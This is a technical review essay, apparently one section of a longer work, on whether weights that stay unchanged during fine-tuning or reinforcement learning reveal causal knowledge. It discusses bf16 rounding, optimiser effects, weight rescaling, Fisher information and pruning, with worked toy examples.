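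If stable weights held causal knowledge, we would expect a sparse core of weights to stay still while the rest adapt. Under reinforcement learning these proportions are reversed, and only a sparse subset of weights changes. If 80% of an 8-billion-weight model stays the same, the supposed causal subnetwork has 6.4 billion weights and presumably also contains the model's spelling, its grammar and most of its shortcuts. Keeping only the weights that stay unchanged over many tasks would shrink the set, but the remaining weights would not necessarily be the causal ones.

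Supervised fine-tuning leaves 6% to 15% of weights unchanged, a small enough share that they could be the sparse core. But when Altaf fine-tuned two small models with 32-bit weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 was unchanged. In an earlier attempt with 16-bit weights, 77% to 98% never changed, and Altaf discarded those runs as an artefact of rounding.

### Changes too small to store

The usual 16-bit format for language models is bfloat16, or bf16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. Near a weight of 0.02, the values it can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so the weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. One step of reinforcement learning may move it by 0.000003. Most training software therefore keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights in which small steps can add up. The bf16 value changes after about 20 steps in the same direction, and may never change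 if the steps keep reversing direction.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, while about 99% of the resulting updates disappeared in the conversion to bf16. The format decides how many changes are visible. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, looked at the same reinforcement learning run of a 30-billion-weight model in four formats:

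| Number format | Weights changed by one step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| 16-bit (FP16, which has finer steps than bf16) | 2.43% |
| 16-bit (bf16) | 0.61% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

More of the stored values change over a whole run than in a single step, so these figures do not contradict those of Mukherjee and colleagues. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) challenge those findings more directly in *RL's Razor*. They repeated a full training run in 32-bit precision, and the model performed just as well, but the weight changes were no longer sparse.

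The fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$ counts some weights as unchanged even though their stored bf16 values differ. For one version of Eurus 7B, lowering the tolerance to $10^{-8}$ reduces the unchanged share from 96.0% to 71.8%. Neighbouring bf16 values above about 0.002 are more than $10^{-5}$ apart, so the weights newly counted as changed must all be smaller than about 0.002, and each moved by at least 0.4% of its own size. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using a relative tolerance that counts a bf16 weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. On a newer set of models, it reports that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The gap between the two kinds of training remains, but the range is much wider.

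Weight changes that are each too small to survive rounding to bf16 can together have a large effect on a model's behaviour. Gao and Gao (2026) tested this in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, using 64 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A single training step raised the 32-bit model's accuracy from 17% to 84%, while the copy rounded to bf16 stayed at 19% for three steps. Comparing the rounded copies would have missed nearly all of the changes that produced this gain.

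Rounding adds a little noise in every direction, which may also help explain why the updates are nearly full rank. Altaf simulated this effect for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose training stages were released separately. Only 13% of the update's directions in the DPO stage, and 3% in the reinforcement learning stage, were stronger than rounding error could produce.

### Where the visible changes fall

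Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes updates look sparse. When they raised the learning rate so that more changes were large enough to survive rounding, most of the sparsity disappeared. But they argue that rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because the changes keep appearing in the same places. They compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model on different data and with different algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, depending on the matrix. The overlap expected by chance was 37% to 47%.

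They also found that reinforcement learning tends not to change what they call principal weights, which they identify by rebuilding each matrix from only its strongest singular directions and marking the largest entries of the result. They cite earlier experiments in which disturbing such weights badly damaged a model's reasoning. This is probably the most encouraging result for the proposal in the literature on weight change, because it suggests that the model relies on some of the weights that stay still.

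Rounding may explain some of the avoidance, because principal weights tend to be large and a large weight has to move further before its stored value changes. Zhu and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on rounding. Training only the weights that were small or not principal, about 70% of the total, closely followed the course of full training, while training only the principal weights did worst of the options they tried. They also report that supervised fine-tuning targets principal weights, even when it reaches similar performance in mathematics. Whether a mechanism stored in those weights looked stable would then depend on the kind of training, even if nothing in the world had changed.

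Which weights stay stable also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most language models train with AdamW, which scales each weight's step to the usual size of its gradients, so that even weights with small gradients move. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, replaced AdamW with plain gradient steps. On Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights and plain steps changed about 0.01%, but average scores on six test sets were similar, at 69.5 and 70.0. The rank of the update fell from 88% of the maximum with AdamW to 26% with plain steps. Two models that had learned the same task about equally well would therefore give very different lists of stable weights.

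A control experiment by Altaf suggests that even the shape of an update may reveal little about what the model learned. Altaf trained one model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of responses, and another on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in a random half, which left no preference to learn. On new pairs, the model trained on the original data favoured the better response 65% of the time, and the other model 51%. Yet their updates had nearly the same size and stable rank, and their leading directions overlapped almost as much as those of two ordinary runs with different seeds (0.27 against 0.28, where 1 means identical). Almost everything visible in the updates therefore came from the text and the training procedure rather than the preference, although the experiment used one small model with modest preference learning, and the two runs shared all their text.

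### Directions and layers

Rounding matters less for measures that summarise a whole matrix, since many tiny errors barely affect its strongest directions. Yu and colleagues, who found that leading singular vectors barely turn, also tested whether different tasks share these vectors. They took BERT models fine-tuned on separate language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and swapped the top 30 singular vectors between them. Performance did not fall much and sometimes rose. They then froze all the singular vectors of a related model, DeBERTa-V3, and trained only how strongly the leading ones acted and combined. This method trained 0.2% of the usual number of parameters and did about as well as other parameter-efficient ways of fine-tuning.

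Many tasks can therefore use some structure in a pretrained matrix as it stands, but a stable direction does not mean that the weights are stable. In some matrices, the update was about as strong as the pretrained matrix in its leading direction, so the weights changed a great deal, and the direction held steady only because the update pointed the same way. The leading directions are also not always stable. Zhu and colleagues studied larger and newer models and found that supervised fine-tuning turned these directions considerably more than reinforcement learning did.

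In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the update instead. They trained small GPT-2-style models first on structured data that wasn't language, such as piano music, artificial grammars and the patterns of cellular automata (rows of cells that change by simple rules), and then on English, Dutch and Chinese text. For each layer, they averaged $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F / \lVert W \rVert_F$ across the four attention matrices, where $\Delta W$ is the change in a matrix during the language stage.

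The more the earlier training reduced the language loss, the less the weights shifted during the language stage, with a correlation of 0.96 across the kinds of data. Models trained first on music or grammars shifted by about 0.34, less than models that started from random weights, and the best needed about 60% as many training tokens to reach the same loss. Training first on protein sequences or random numbers did not reduce the shift. These results would be expected if the models learned something reusable from music and grammars that the language stage then left in place. However, the lower loss did not consistently improve scores on tests of linguistic ability. Training first on English Wikipedia did much better than training first on any other data, and led to the smallest shift.

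Part of the correlation could arise because the shift is measured relative to $\lVert W \rVert_F$. If the first stage makes the weights larger, the same update gives a smaller relative shift. There is evidence against this being the full explanation, since one of the cellular automata changed the weights strongly in the first stage but did not reduce the shift in the second.

An average over a layer cannot identify a subnetwork. Suppose all the weights in a matrix have the same magnitude. A shift of 0.34 could then mean that every weight changed by 34%, which leaves no stable subnetwork, or that about 12% of the weights changed by 100% and the rest did not change. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the changes in individual weights, which raises the problems of tolerance and rounding.

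### One function, two sets of weights

Perfectly precise measurements would still leave a difficulty, because different weights can compute exactly the same function. Take a network with two weights,

$$f(x) = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{relu}(w_1 x)$$

where relu leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying $w_1$ by 10 and dividing $w_2$ by 10 changes no output, for any input. It does change the gradients. For a positive input and a positive $w_1$, the chain rule gives

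$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\, w_2 x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\, w_1 x$$

so the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight. After the rescaling, $w_1$ is 10 times larger and its gradient 10 times smaller, which makes its relative change 100 times smaller. For $w_2$ everything is reversed, and its relative change is 100 times larger.

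To put numbers to it, let both weights start at 1, let the input be 1 and the target 2, and take one gradient step on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.001:

| Weight | Before the step | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$, original | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| $w_2$, original | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| $w_1$, rescaled | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001% |
| $w_2$, rescaled | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% |

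In the original network, the two weights look equally stable. In the rescaled one, $w_1$ looks like fixed knowledge and $w_2$ like the part that adapts, although the two networks gave identical outputs before the step and were trained on the same example. An optimiser like AdamW reduces the discrepancy without removing it. If it moves every weight by 0.001 regardless of its gradient, the relative changes in the rescaled network are 0.01% and 1%, compared with 0.1% for both weights in the original.

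A natural remedy is to measure something that rescaling cannot affect, such as the product $w_1 w_2$, which determines the output for positive inputs. This measures a finished change the same way at any scale, but the change that training produces still depends on the scale. After the plain gradient step, the product is about 1.002 in the original network and 1.100 in the rescaled one.

The scales that pretraining settles on influence which weights stay still, in addition to what the network has learned. These scales may themselves be meaningful, since pretraining does not pick among equivalent sets of weights at random. Zhu and colleagues have shown how strong this influence can be in a real language model. In two layers of Qwen3-4B, they rotated the matrices that carry information through the attention heads so that the rotations cancelled and the model's outputs stayed exactly the same.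 They then ran reinforcement learning as before. In the layers they had left alone, the updates landed largely on the same weights as in an ordinary run, but in the rotated layers the overlap dropped to chance. Since the rotation did not change what the model could do, what a layer computes cannot by itself determine which of its weights stay still.

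## Why a weight stays still during fine-tuning

A weight can stay still for several unrelated reasons, and the arithmetic of training gives a way to list them. With plain gradient steps, fine-tuning changes weight $i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{B} \sum_{n=1}^{B} g_{i,t,n}$$

where $g_{i,t,n}$ is the gradient on the weight from example $n$ at step $t$, $B$ is the number of examples per step, $T$ is the number of steps and $\eta$ is the learning rate. This total can be small because:

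1. The weight has no influence on the loss for the new data, so every gradient is zero. The input weights for a word that never occurs in the new data are an example.
2. The weight is already right for the new data, so its gradients average out to zero.
3. Larger gradients cancel. Two kinds of text may pull a shared weight in opposite directions, or late steps may undo early ones.
4. The whole layer receives small gradients, because of its position in the network or the scale of its weights.
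5. The training procedure limits movement, through a low learning rate, few steps, rounding, or clipping, which scales down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a set limit.

The proposal needs the second reason to be the usual one.

### A cause, a shortcut and a dead weight

A regression with three weights is enough to show how these reasons mix. In the seaside town, let $X_1$ be sunshine, $Y$ ice-cream sales, $X_2$ the number of wrappers in the bins and $X_3$ the depth of snow, which is always zero in summer. The first three are deviations from their averages, in suitable units. In the pretraining data,

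$$Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2, \qquad X_3 = 0$$

where $X_1$ and the two noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. Sunshine causes sales, and sales cause wrappers. Wrappers are therefore a shortcut for predicting sales: they help, but filling the bins with wrappers would not sell a single ice cream.

The model predicts $\hat{Y} = w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2 + w_3 X_3$, and its loss is half the squared error. Sunshine and wrappers each differ from the true sales by an independent error of variance 1, so the best prediction is their average, with $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$. The snow weight $w_3$ can be anything, so we suppose it is still at its random starting value of 0.7. Using the wrappers as well as sunshine halves the loss from 0.5 to 0.25, so the model learns the shortcut during pretraining.

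Fine-tuning to the end on three kinds of new data gives these weights:

| New data | Sunshine, $w_1$ | Wrappers, $w_2$ | Snow, $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| (a) Same relations as before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| (b) Wrappers become unrelated noise | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| (c) Sunshine has twice the effect on sales | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In (a), nothing moves apart from small fluctuations, so the shortcut looks exactly as stable as the cause.

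In (b), the council starts moving rubbish between bins at random, which turns $X_2$ into noise of variance 1. The effect of sunshine on sales is the same as before, but its weight changes as much as the shortcut's, and only the dead snow weight stays the same.

In (c), a second kiosk opens, so $Y = 2X_1 + N_Y$, while wrappers still follow sales. The sunshine weight has to double. The only live weight that stays the same is the one on wrappers, which is the shortcut. A ranking by stability would therefore put snow first, wrappers second and sunshine last.

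A defender of the proposal could object that something causal did stay fixed in (c), namely the mechanism by which sales produce wrappers. This is true, and the general solution shows how the weights depend on it. If sunshine has effect $a$ on sales, and the two noise terms have variances $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, then

$$w_1 = a(1 - k), \qquad w_2 = k, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

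The wrapper weight stays at 0.5 because it does not depend on $a$. Sales cause wrappers, so this stability does not mean that wrappers cause sales. The sunshine weight depends on both mechanisms, so it changes when either one does.

A model that predicted sales from sunshine alone, the only direct cause of sales, would behave as Bengio and colleagues' theorem requires. Its single weight would be 1 after pretraining, stay at 1 in (a) and (b), and move to 2 in (c). But the pretraining loss doesn't restrict a model to direct causes, and here the loss is lower when the model also uses the wrappers.

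The result in (c) also depends on when training stops. At the start the gradient is $-0.5$ on the sunshine weight and $-1$ on the wrapper weight, so the shortcut moves faster at first. With very small steps, the wrapper weight rises to about 0.63 while the sunshine weight reaches only 0.61, then returns to 0.5 as the sunshine weight approaches 1. Someone comparing weights at that peak would conclude that the shortcut had adapted most, but after further training would conclude that it had never moved.

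### What the optimiser adds

AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, changes which of these reasons matter. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced it as a correction to an older optimiser, Adam. In the form that common software uses, each step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \left( \frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon} + \lambda w \right)$$

where $\hat{m}$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $\hat{v}$ a running average of their squares, $\epsilon$ a tiny constant and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay.

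If every gradient on a weight became a thousand times larger, the fraction in Adam's update would hardly change. Small gradients therefore do little to keep a weight still, unless they are so small that $\epsilon$ dominates. Clipping also matters less, because shrinking all gradients by the same factor leaves the fraction unchanged. How far a weight moves depends mainly on how consistent its gradients are from step to step. Over 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight whose gradient always has the same sign and size moves about 0.1, while one whose gradients are pure noise moves about 0.001. A dead weight has no gradients, so the fraction doesn't move it.

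Weight decay does move the dead weight. The term $\lambda w$ shrinks every weight by the same proportion at each step, whatever its gradient. In the older method that Loshchilov and Hutter replaced, weights with large gradients shrank less. In case (a), decay pulls the sunshine and wrapper weights slightly below 0.5, where the gradient starts to push them back. The snow weight, which is the dead one, has no gradient to counter the decay, so over a very long run it would shrink towards zero while the other two stayed just below 0.5.

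Fine-tuning is usually too short for weight decay to shrink a dead weight much. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01, a dead weight loses about 0.3% of its size in 15,000 steps. That is close to the smallest change bf16 can represent, so some dead weights would count as changed and others as stable.

Rounding can also keep a weight still when it should move. If the software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, rounding mostly delays the updates. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, a 2026 paper on this "weight sticking", attributes slower reinforcement learning in bf16 to weights that do not change for several steps at a time. Without the 32-bit copy, the updates are lost permanently. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, found that 9 of 12 public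 codebases for robot-control models had a default or documented recipe that trained without one.

Singh then fine-tuned one such model, π0.5, on the same demonstrations with and without the copy. At a low learning rate without the copy, rounding erased over 99% of the updates to bf16 weights at every check, and the simulated robot succeeded in 5.1% of its attempts. With the copy, it succeeded in 80.9%. The weights that stayed still without the copy were not already right for the task, since moving them improved the results so much.

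The same cause appears in public fine-tunes of SmolVLA, a smaller robot model. Across 40 of them, a median of 22% of the weights Singh sampled were identical to the original, and about 12% were too large for any single step at that learning rate to change. Size alone therefore explains roughly half of the stable weights in a typical model.

Miahi and Belilovsky regard the learning rate as the main control on how many weights visibly change in reinforcement learning. Developers choose low rates because high ones make training unstable, not because of what the weights encode. These low rates help explain why so few weights change.

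### Telling dead weights from correct ones

In case (a), the average gradient is zero on the sunshine weight and on the snow weight. The difference is in the individual examples. On a sunny day with unexpectedly low sales, the gradient pulls the sunshine weight down, and on another day it pulls it up. The gradient on the snow weight is zero every day. Squaring the gradients before averaging them prevents the pulls from cancelling, and this gives the Fisher information:

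$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i} \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is an outcome drawn from the model's own predicted distribution for input $x$. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) uses the fact that near a minimum of the loss, $F_i$ equals the curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away. Moving the weight by $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2} F_i \delta^2$.

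If the ice-cream model's prediction is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, $F_i$ is the average of $X_i^2$, which is 1 for sunshine, 3 for wrappers and 0 for snow. Moving the sunshine weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005, moving the wrapper weight by 0.1 raises it by 0.015, and moving the snow weight doesn't change it. Fisher information therefore distinguishes the dead snow weight from the sunshine and wrapper weights, which are already right. Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning could not do this.

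It also makes the shortcut look three times as important as the cause, because wrappers vary more than sunshine. They pick up the noise in sales and add some of their own. The gap depends partly on units, since counting wrappers by the dozen would change $F_2$. Multiplying each value by its squared weight removes that dependence, but the ratio is still one to three, with 0.25 for sunshine and 0.75 for wrappers.

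No refinement of the formula would fix this. Picture a second town where wrappers really do cause sales, because people can exchange them for vouchers. Sunshine still has variance 1, but now

$$X_2 = X_1 + M_2, \qquad Y = 0.5\,X_1 + 0.5\,X_2 + M_Y$$

where $M_2$ has variance 2 and $M_Y$ has variance 0.5. If all the noise is normally distributed, the two towns produce sunshine, wrappers and sales with exactly the same joint distribution. A model trained in either town would end with the same weights, gradients and Fisher information. In the voucher town, $w_2$ is a true causal effect, and in the first town it is a shortcut. Any measure computed from the model and such data must give it the same value in both, so distinguishing them takes interventions or further assumptions.

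In large networks, Fisher information only approximately distinguishes even the weights that affect the output from those that don't. Researchers normally compute a separate value, $F_i$, for each weight and ignore how weights interact. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this approximation by adding noise to the weights of a network that played the video game Breakout. Noise aimed at weights with low Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the measure was informative. But noise confined to weights that should have had no effect did just as much harm as the low-Fisher noise. They concluded that they had been overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

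### Importance measured apart from movement

Kirkpatrick and colleagues wanted these estimates to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on task A and then on task B loses its ability at task A. Forgetting is evidence against inferring a weight's importance from its stability. If the weights that mattered for old abilities stayed still without being constrained, there would be much less forgetting.

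Their method, elastic weight consolidation, first measures each weight's Fisher information on task A and then adds a penalty while the network learns task B:

$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \sum_i \frac{s}{2} F_i \left(w_i - w_i^A\right)^2$$

where $w_i^A$ is the weight's value after task A and $s$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each weight is on a spring, stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. They tested it on handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. Plain training forgot the earlier tasks, and equally stiff springs for all weights left the network unable to learn the new ones properly. Elastic weight consolidation managed both. In a harder test with ten Atari games, networks trained without it never got beyond the equivalent of one game's human-level score in total, while networks trained with it learned to play several.

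Kirkpatrick and colleagues work in the opposite direction from the proposal. They measure importance first and then impose stability, and the weights they protect include shortcuts. In case (b) with $s = 1$, their penalty lets the sunshine weight, the cause, move from 0.5 to 0.75 and the wrapper weight, the shortcut, move from 0.5 to 0.375. The shortcut moves half as far because the penalty on changing it is three times as strong. A later search for stable weights in this model would therefore rank the shortcut near the top.

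Synaptic intelligence measures importance during the original training instead of afterwards. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, give each weight credit for its share of the fall in the loss. At every step they multiply the weight's gradient by its movement, and they add up these products with the sign reversed:

$$\omega_i = -\sum_t g_{i,t}\, \Delta w_{i,t}, \qquad \Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{(\Delta w_i)^2 + \xi}$$

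The importance $\Omega_i$ is the credit divided by the squared distance between the weight's first and last values, and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the sunshine and wrapper weights start at zero and pretraining takes very small steps. The loss falls from 1 to 0.25. The sunshine weight accounts for 0.1875 of that drop, the wrapper weight for 0.5625, and the snow weight for none. The sunshine and wrapper weights each move 0.5, so dividing their contributions by the squared distance, 0.25, gives importances of 0.75 and 2.25. This is the same one-to-three ratio as before. Zenke and colleagues explain that the methods should agree because, for a quadratic loss, their measure reduces to the curvature when averaged over random starting points.

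*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out that, with plain gradient steps, the credit is proportional to the sum of the weight's squared updates. A weight's importance therefore depends on how much it moves while the network learns the old task. Its movement on a later task is not counted.

AdamW further weakens the connection between a weight's importance and how far it moves. In *Fishers for Free*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) replaced the Fisher information with the running average of squared gradients that Adam already keeps. The average worked about as well in all six settings they tried, including merging models and preventing forgetting. AdamW divides every step by the square root of this average, $\hat{v}$, so it cancels out much of the difference between sensitive and insensitive weights before it moves them.

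### Depth and size

Fine-tuning tends to change the later layers of a network, those near the output, more than the early ones. Early layers may change less because they store general knowledge that every task can reuse, or because smaller updates reach them. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tried to separate these explanations with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights. Billa fed each model the same 290 inputs before and after fine-tuning and measured how much its activations had changed at seven depths. The change grew towards the output in 189 of the 190 runs without the control described next.

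For the control, Billa rescaled the update after every step so that each layer's weights changed by exactly 0.1% of their norm. If unequal updates fully explained the growth with depth, it should have disappeared. In BERT, OPT and GPT-2, which run each layer's two main parts one after the other, the growth remained in 10 of 12 combinations of model and training objective. In Pythia and CodeGen, which run the two parts side by side, it remained in only 2 of 8. These were small models, with up to 350 million weights. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion weights, one model of each type showed the growth when trained to predict the next token, including a Pythia model whose smaller version had lost it.

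Unequal updates therefore explain some of the stability of early layers, and how much depends on the architecture, the objective and the size of the model. The rest may not reflect stored knowledge either. Changes in earlier layers also affect the activations of later ones, so we should expect activations to change somewhat more in later layers even if every layer's weights change equally.

Billa's measurements also include a clear case of cancelling gradients. Barlow Twins, an objective that trains a model to represent two versions of an input alike, produced gradients on BERT's final activations about 60 times as large as those from judging whether one sentence follows another. But the Barlow Twins gradients pointed in such different directions that their average was almost zero. The sentence task's gradients were small but pointed in similar directions, because BERT began by answering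 "yes" for 88% of the pairs when "yes" was correct for only half. The sentence task produced the steeper change with depth.

Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, fine-tuned a language model and an image model and found that the largest gradients tended to fall on small weights. The pattern was weaker in an image model trained from scratch. Zhou and colleagues suggest that large weights encode important features from pretraining and so change less readily, or that big networks have enough spare capacity to learn a new task without changing the large weights. The pattern was stronger in a large image model than in a tiny one, which supports the second explanation.

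The first suggestion is close to the proposal, but there is a more mundane explanation. In the two-weight network $w_2 \cdot \mathrm{relu}(w_1 x)$, rescaling gave the smaller weight the larger gradient without changing what the network computed. Something similar could happen in a large network once pretraining has made some weights much larger than their neighbours. This would also explain why the pattern is weak at the start of training, when the weights in a layer have similar sizes.

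Zhou and colleagues built an optimiser, NanoAdam, that updates only the smallest weights, and models trained with it forgot less of earlier tasks than models trained with the alternatives they tested. This is some evidence that large weights matter to what the network already does, but it is not evidence about causes. The overlap between small weights and large gradients was also far from complete, since even the smallest 10% of weights did not include all of those with the top 0.001% of gradients. Still, large weights tend to receive smaller gradients and also need larger updates to change in bf16. Stable weights will therefore tend to be large, so anyone who attributes their stability to causal knowledge should first compare them with other weights of the same size.

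### Reading robustness into a change of 0.183%

Researchers can easily draw a large conclusion from a small change in weights. In *Decoding Dynamic Visual Experience from Calcium Imaging via Cell-Pattern-Aware Pretraining*, Bae, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network on calcium imaging of mouse brains, which records the activity of neurons as changes in brightness. They pretrained it on types of neuron with regular activity, then fine-tuned it on types with irregular activity to reconstruct the film a mouse was watching. Fine-tuning changed the encoder, which turns neural activity into an internal representation, by 0.183% of its norm, while the biases in the output layer grew 12.4 times larger. Bae and colleagues took this to mean that the encoder's features were "robust and generalizable".

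Pretraining clearly helped. The reconstructions scored 0.593 for similarity to the real frames, against 0.528 for a network trained from scratch on all the neurons. This is evidence that the encoder is useful, but it doesn't depend on how far the encoder's weights moved, and the 0.183% figure for that movement has several other possible explanations.

The percentage change in the encoder is relative to its norm, which Bae and colleagues give as about 222,909. A hundred million weights of a typical size, say 0.02, would have a norm of only 200, so some of the encoder's parameters must be far larger than that, and they dominate the percentage. A change of 0.183% comes to about 408, which would be enough to rewrite a hundred million ordinary weights completely. The percentage would be the same whether the change fell on ordinary weights or on the enormous ones. The growth of the output biases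 has the opposite problem, because biases often start near zero, where a small absolute change is a large relative one.

Most of the learning may also have happened in the rest of the network. The fine-tuning data came from different animals, so Bae and colleagues gave every neuron a new, random set of input weights and trained these together with the encoder and the output layer. If the new parts could remove most of the error, the encoder would receive little consistent gradient, whatever the quality of its features. The network they pretrained on the irregular neurons instead would be a useful control. It transferred badly, identifying the direction of moving stripes 21.3% of the time, against 55.5% for the main version. If its encoder also changed by only a fraction of a percent, such a small change would not be a sign of robust features.

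The paper's own freezing experiments suggest that the small change of 0.183% mattered. Reconstructions failed badly after freezing only the early, middle or late layers of the encoder during fine-tuning, although freezing the whole encoder preserved more of the image. If the change had been negligible, preventing part of it should have made little difference.

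## Removing and transplanting weights to see whether they matter

Most experiments that intervene on the weights or components of fine-tuned models were designed to locate what fine-tuning added, not what it left unchanged. They are still relevant to the proposal, because for each one we can ask whether a search for stable weights would have found the weights or components that mattered.

### Copying fine-tuned values into the pretrained model

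Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the place where a model stores a skill it has learned in fine-tuning. They worked mainly with RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million weights, and had both its pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and its fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. Their method, grafting, copies the fine-tuned value of every weight inside a mask $\gamma$ into the pretrained model:

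$$\theta(\gamma) = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the grafted model does the task about as well as the fine-tuned one, the changes inside the mask were enough, and the task did not need the changes outside it.

To find a small mask, Panigrahi and colleagues started from the 0.001% of weights that had changed most during fine-tuning. They then adjusted the mask with 100 gradient steps that lowered the grafted model's loss on the task, without training the weights any further. Masks with at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The average score fell from 92.0 to 91.3 on tasks with a single sentence, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, and from 84.3 to 80.9 on tasks with pairs of sentences. These models had trained on 4,096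 examples per class. With up to 50,000 per class, a mask of 0.03% was enough.

A mask made only of the weights that had moved furthest did much worse than a learned mask of the same small size. The learned mask started from the ranking by movement, and its final version agreed with that ranking in many places, but the ranking alone was a poor guide to which changes the task needed.

Many of the weight changes may even have been harmful. Grafting, which undoes the changes to 99.99% of the weights, improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On single-sentence tasks, the average calibration error fell from 7.5 to 2.5 percentage points. A grafted model trained to classify sentiment in news articles also did at least 5 points better on reviews than the fully fine-tuned one. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that grafting avoids fitting the quirks of a particular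 dataset. If so, many weights had moved because of those quirks, whether or not what they encoded was still valid.

If large movement is weak evidence that a change matters, we should not expect small movement to be strong evidence that a weight matters. Grafting cannot test this directly, because a weight that did not move has the same value in both models, so including it in the mask changes nothing.

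In a harsher test in the same paper, Panigrahi and colleagues kept the fine-tuned values of some weights, chosen by standard pruning rules, and set all the others to zero without retraining. The model lost the skill even when they kept 90% of the weights. The few thousand grafted values therefore work only when much of the pretrained network is kept. This is evidence that the weights the task did not need to change matter as a group, but, as with reinforcement learning, that group is far too large to be a sparse core. Even if each of the 13 tasks had its own mask covering 0.01% of the weights, at least 99.87% of the model would be outside all the masks.

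Two further results limit how far the findings generalise. First, the small masks worked for models trained with plain gradient steps, but after training on a single task with AdamW, Panigrahi and colleagues found no small mask that performed well unless they had added a penalty on the total movement of the weights. Second, they report that most of the weights in their masks were of three types, one of which was the layer-normalisation weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that these weights hardly differed before and after reinforcement learning, so a type of weight that barely changes in one kind of training can be part of the decisive change in another.

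### Keeping the weights that grow

Pruning deletes weights to make a model smaller, and the usual method, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest. Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, pointed out a weakness of this method when the model is pretrained. Fine-tuning moves most weights so little that their sizes in the pretrained model largely settle which ones the method will delete, whatever the new task. They proposed keeping the weights that move away from zero instead. Apart from a constant factor, each weight's score is

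$$S_i = -\sum_t g_{i,t}\, w_{i,t}$$

where $g_{i,t}$ is the gradient on the weight at step $t$ and $w_{i,t}$ its value. The score rises while training pushes the weight away from zero and falls while training pushes it towards zero.

Each term, $-g\,w$, also estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were deleted at that step, since deletion changes the weight by $-w$. Because this estimate ignores curvature, it can miss weights that the model needs. If a weight is already right for the new task, its gradients average out to zero and its score stays near zero, however badly the model would do without it. The proposal is meant to find causal knowledge in these weights.

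Sanh and colleagues pruned BERT while fine-tuning it to answer questions about a passage. The unpruned model scored 88.1 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. With 3% of the weights left, magnitude pruning scored 54.5 and movement pruning 76.3. A variant of movement pruning with a fixed threshold for each weight's importance score reached 79.9. When more than 70% of the weights remained, magnitude pruning did better than the alternatives and scored as well as the unpruned model or slightly worse.

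The result for heavy pruning suggests that weights the new task is strengthening are more useful to keep than weights that were large from the start. The result for light pruning mildly supports the proposal, since large weights tend to be stable and deleting the small ones did the least damage. But Sanh and colleagues pruned during fine-tuning, so the surviving weights could learn to compensate for the deleted ones. Their experiment shows which weights make a good small model after further training, and these may differ from the ones the original model relied on.

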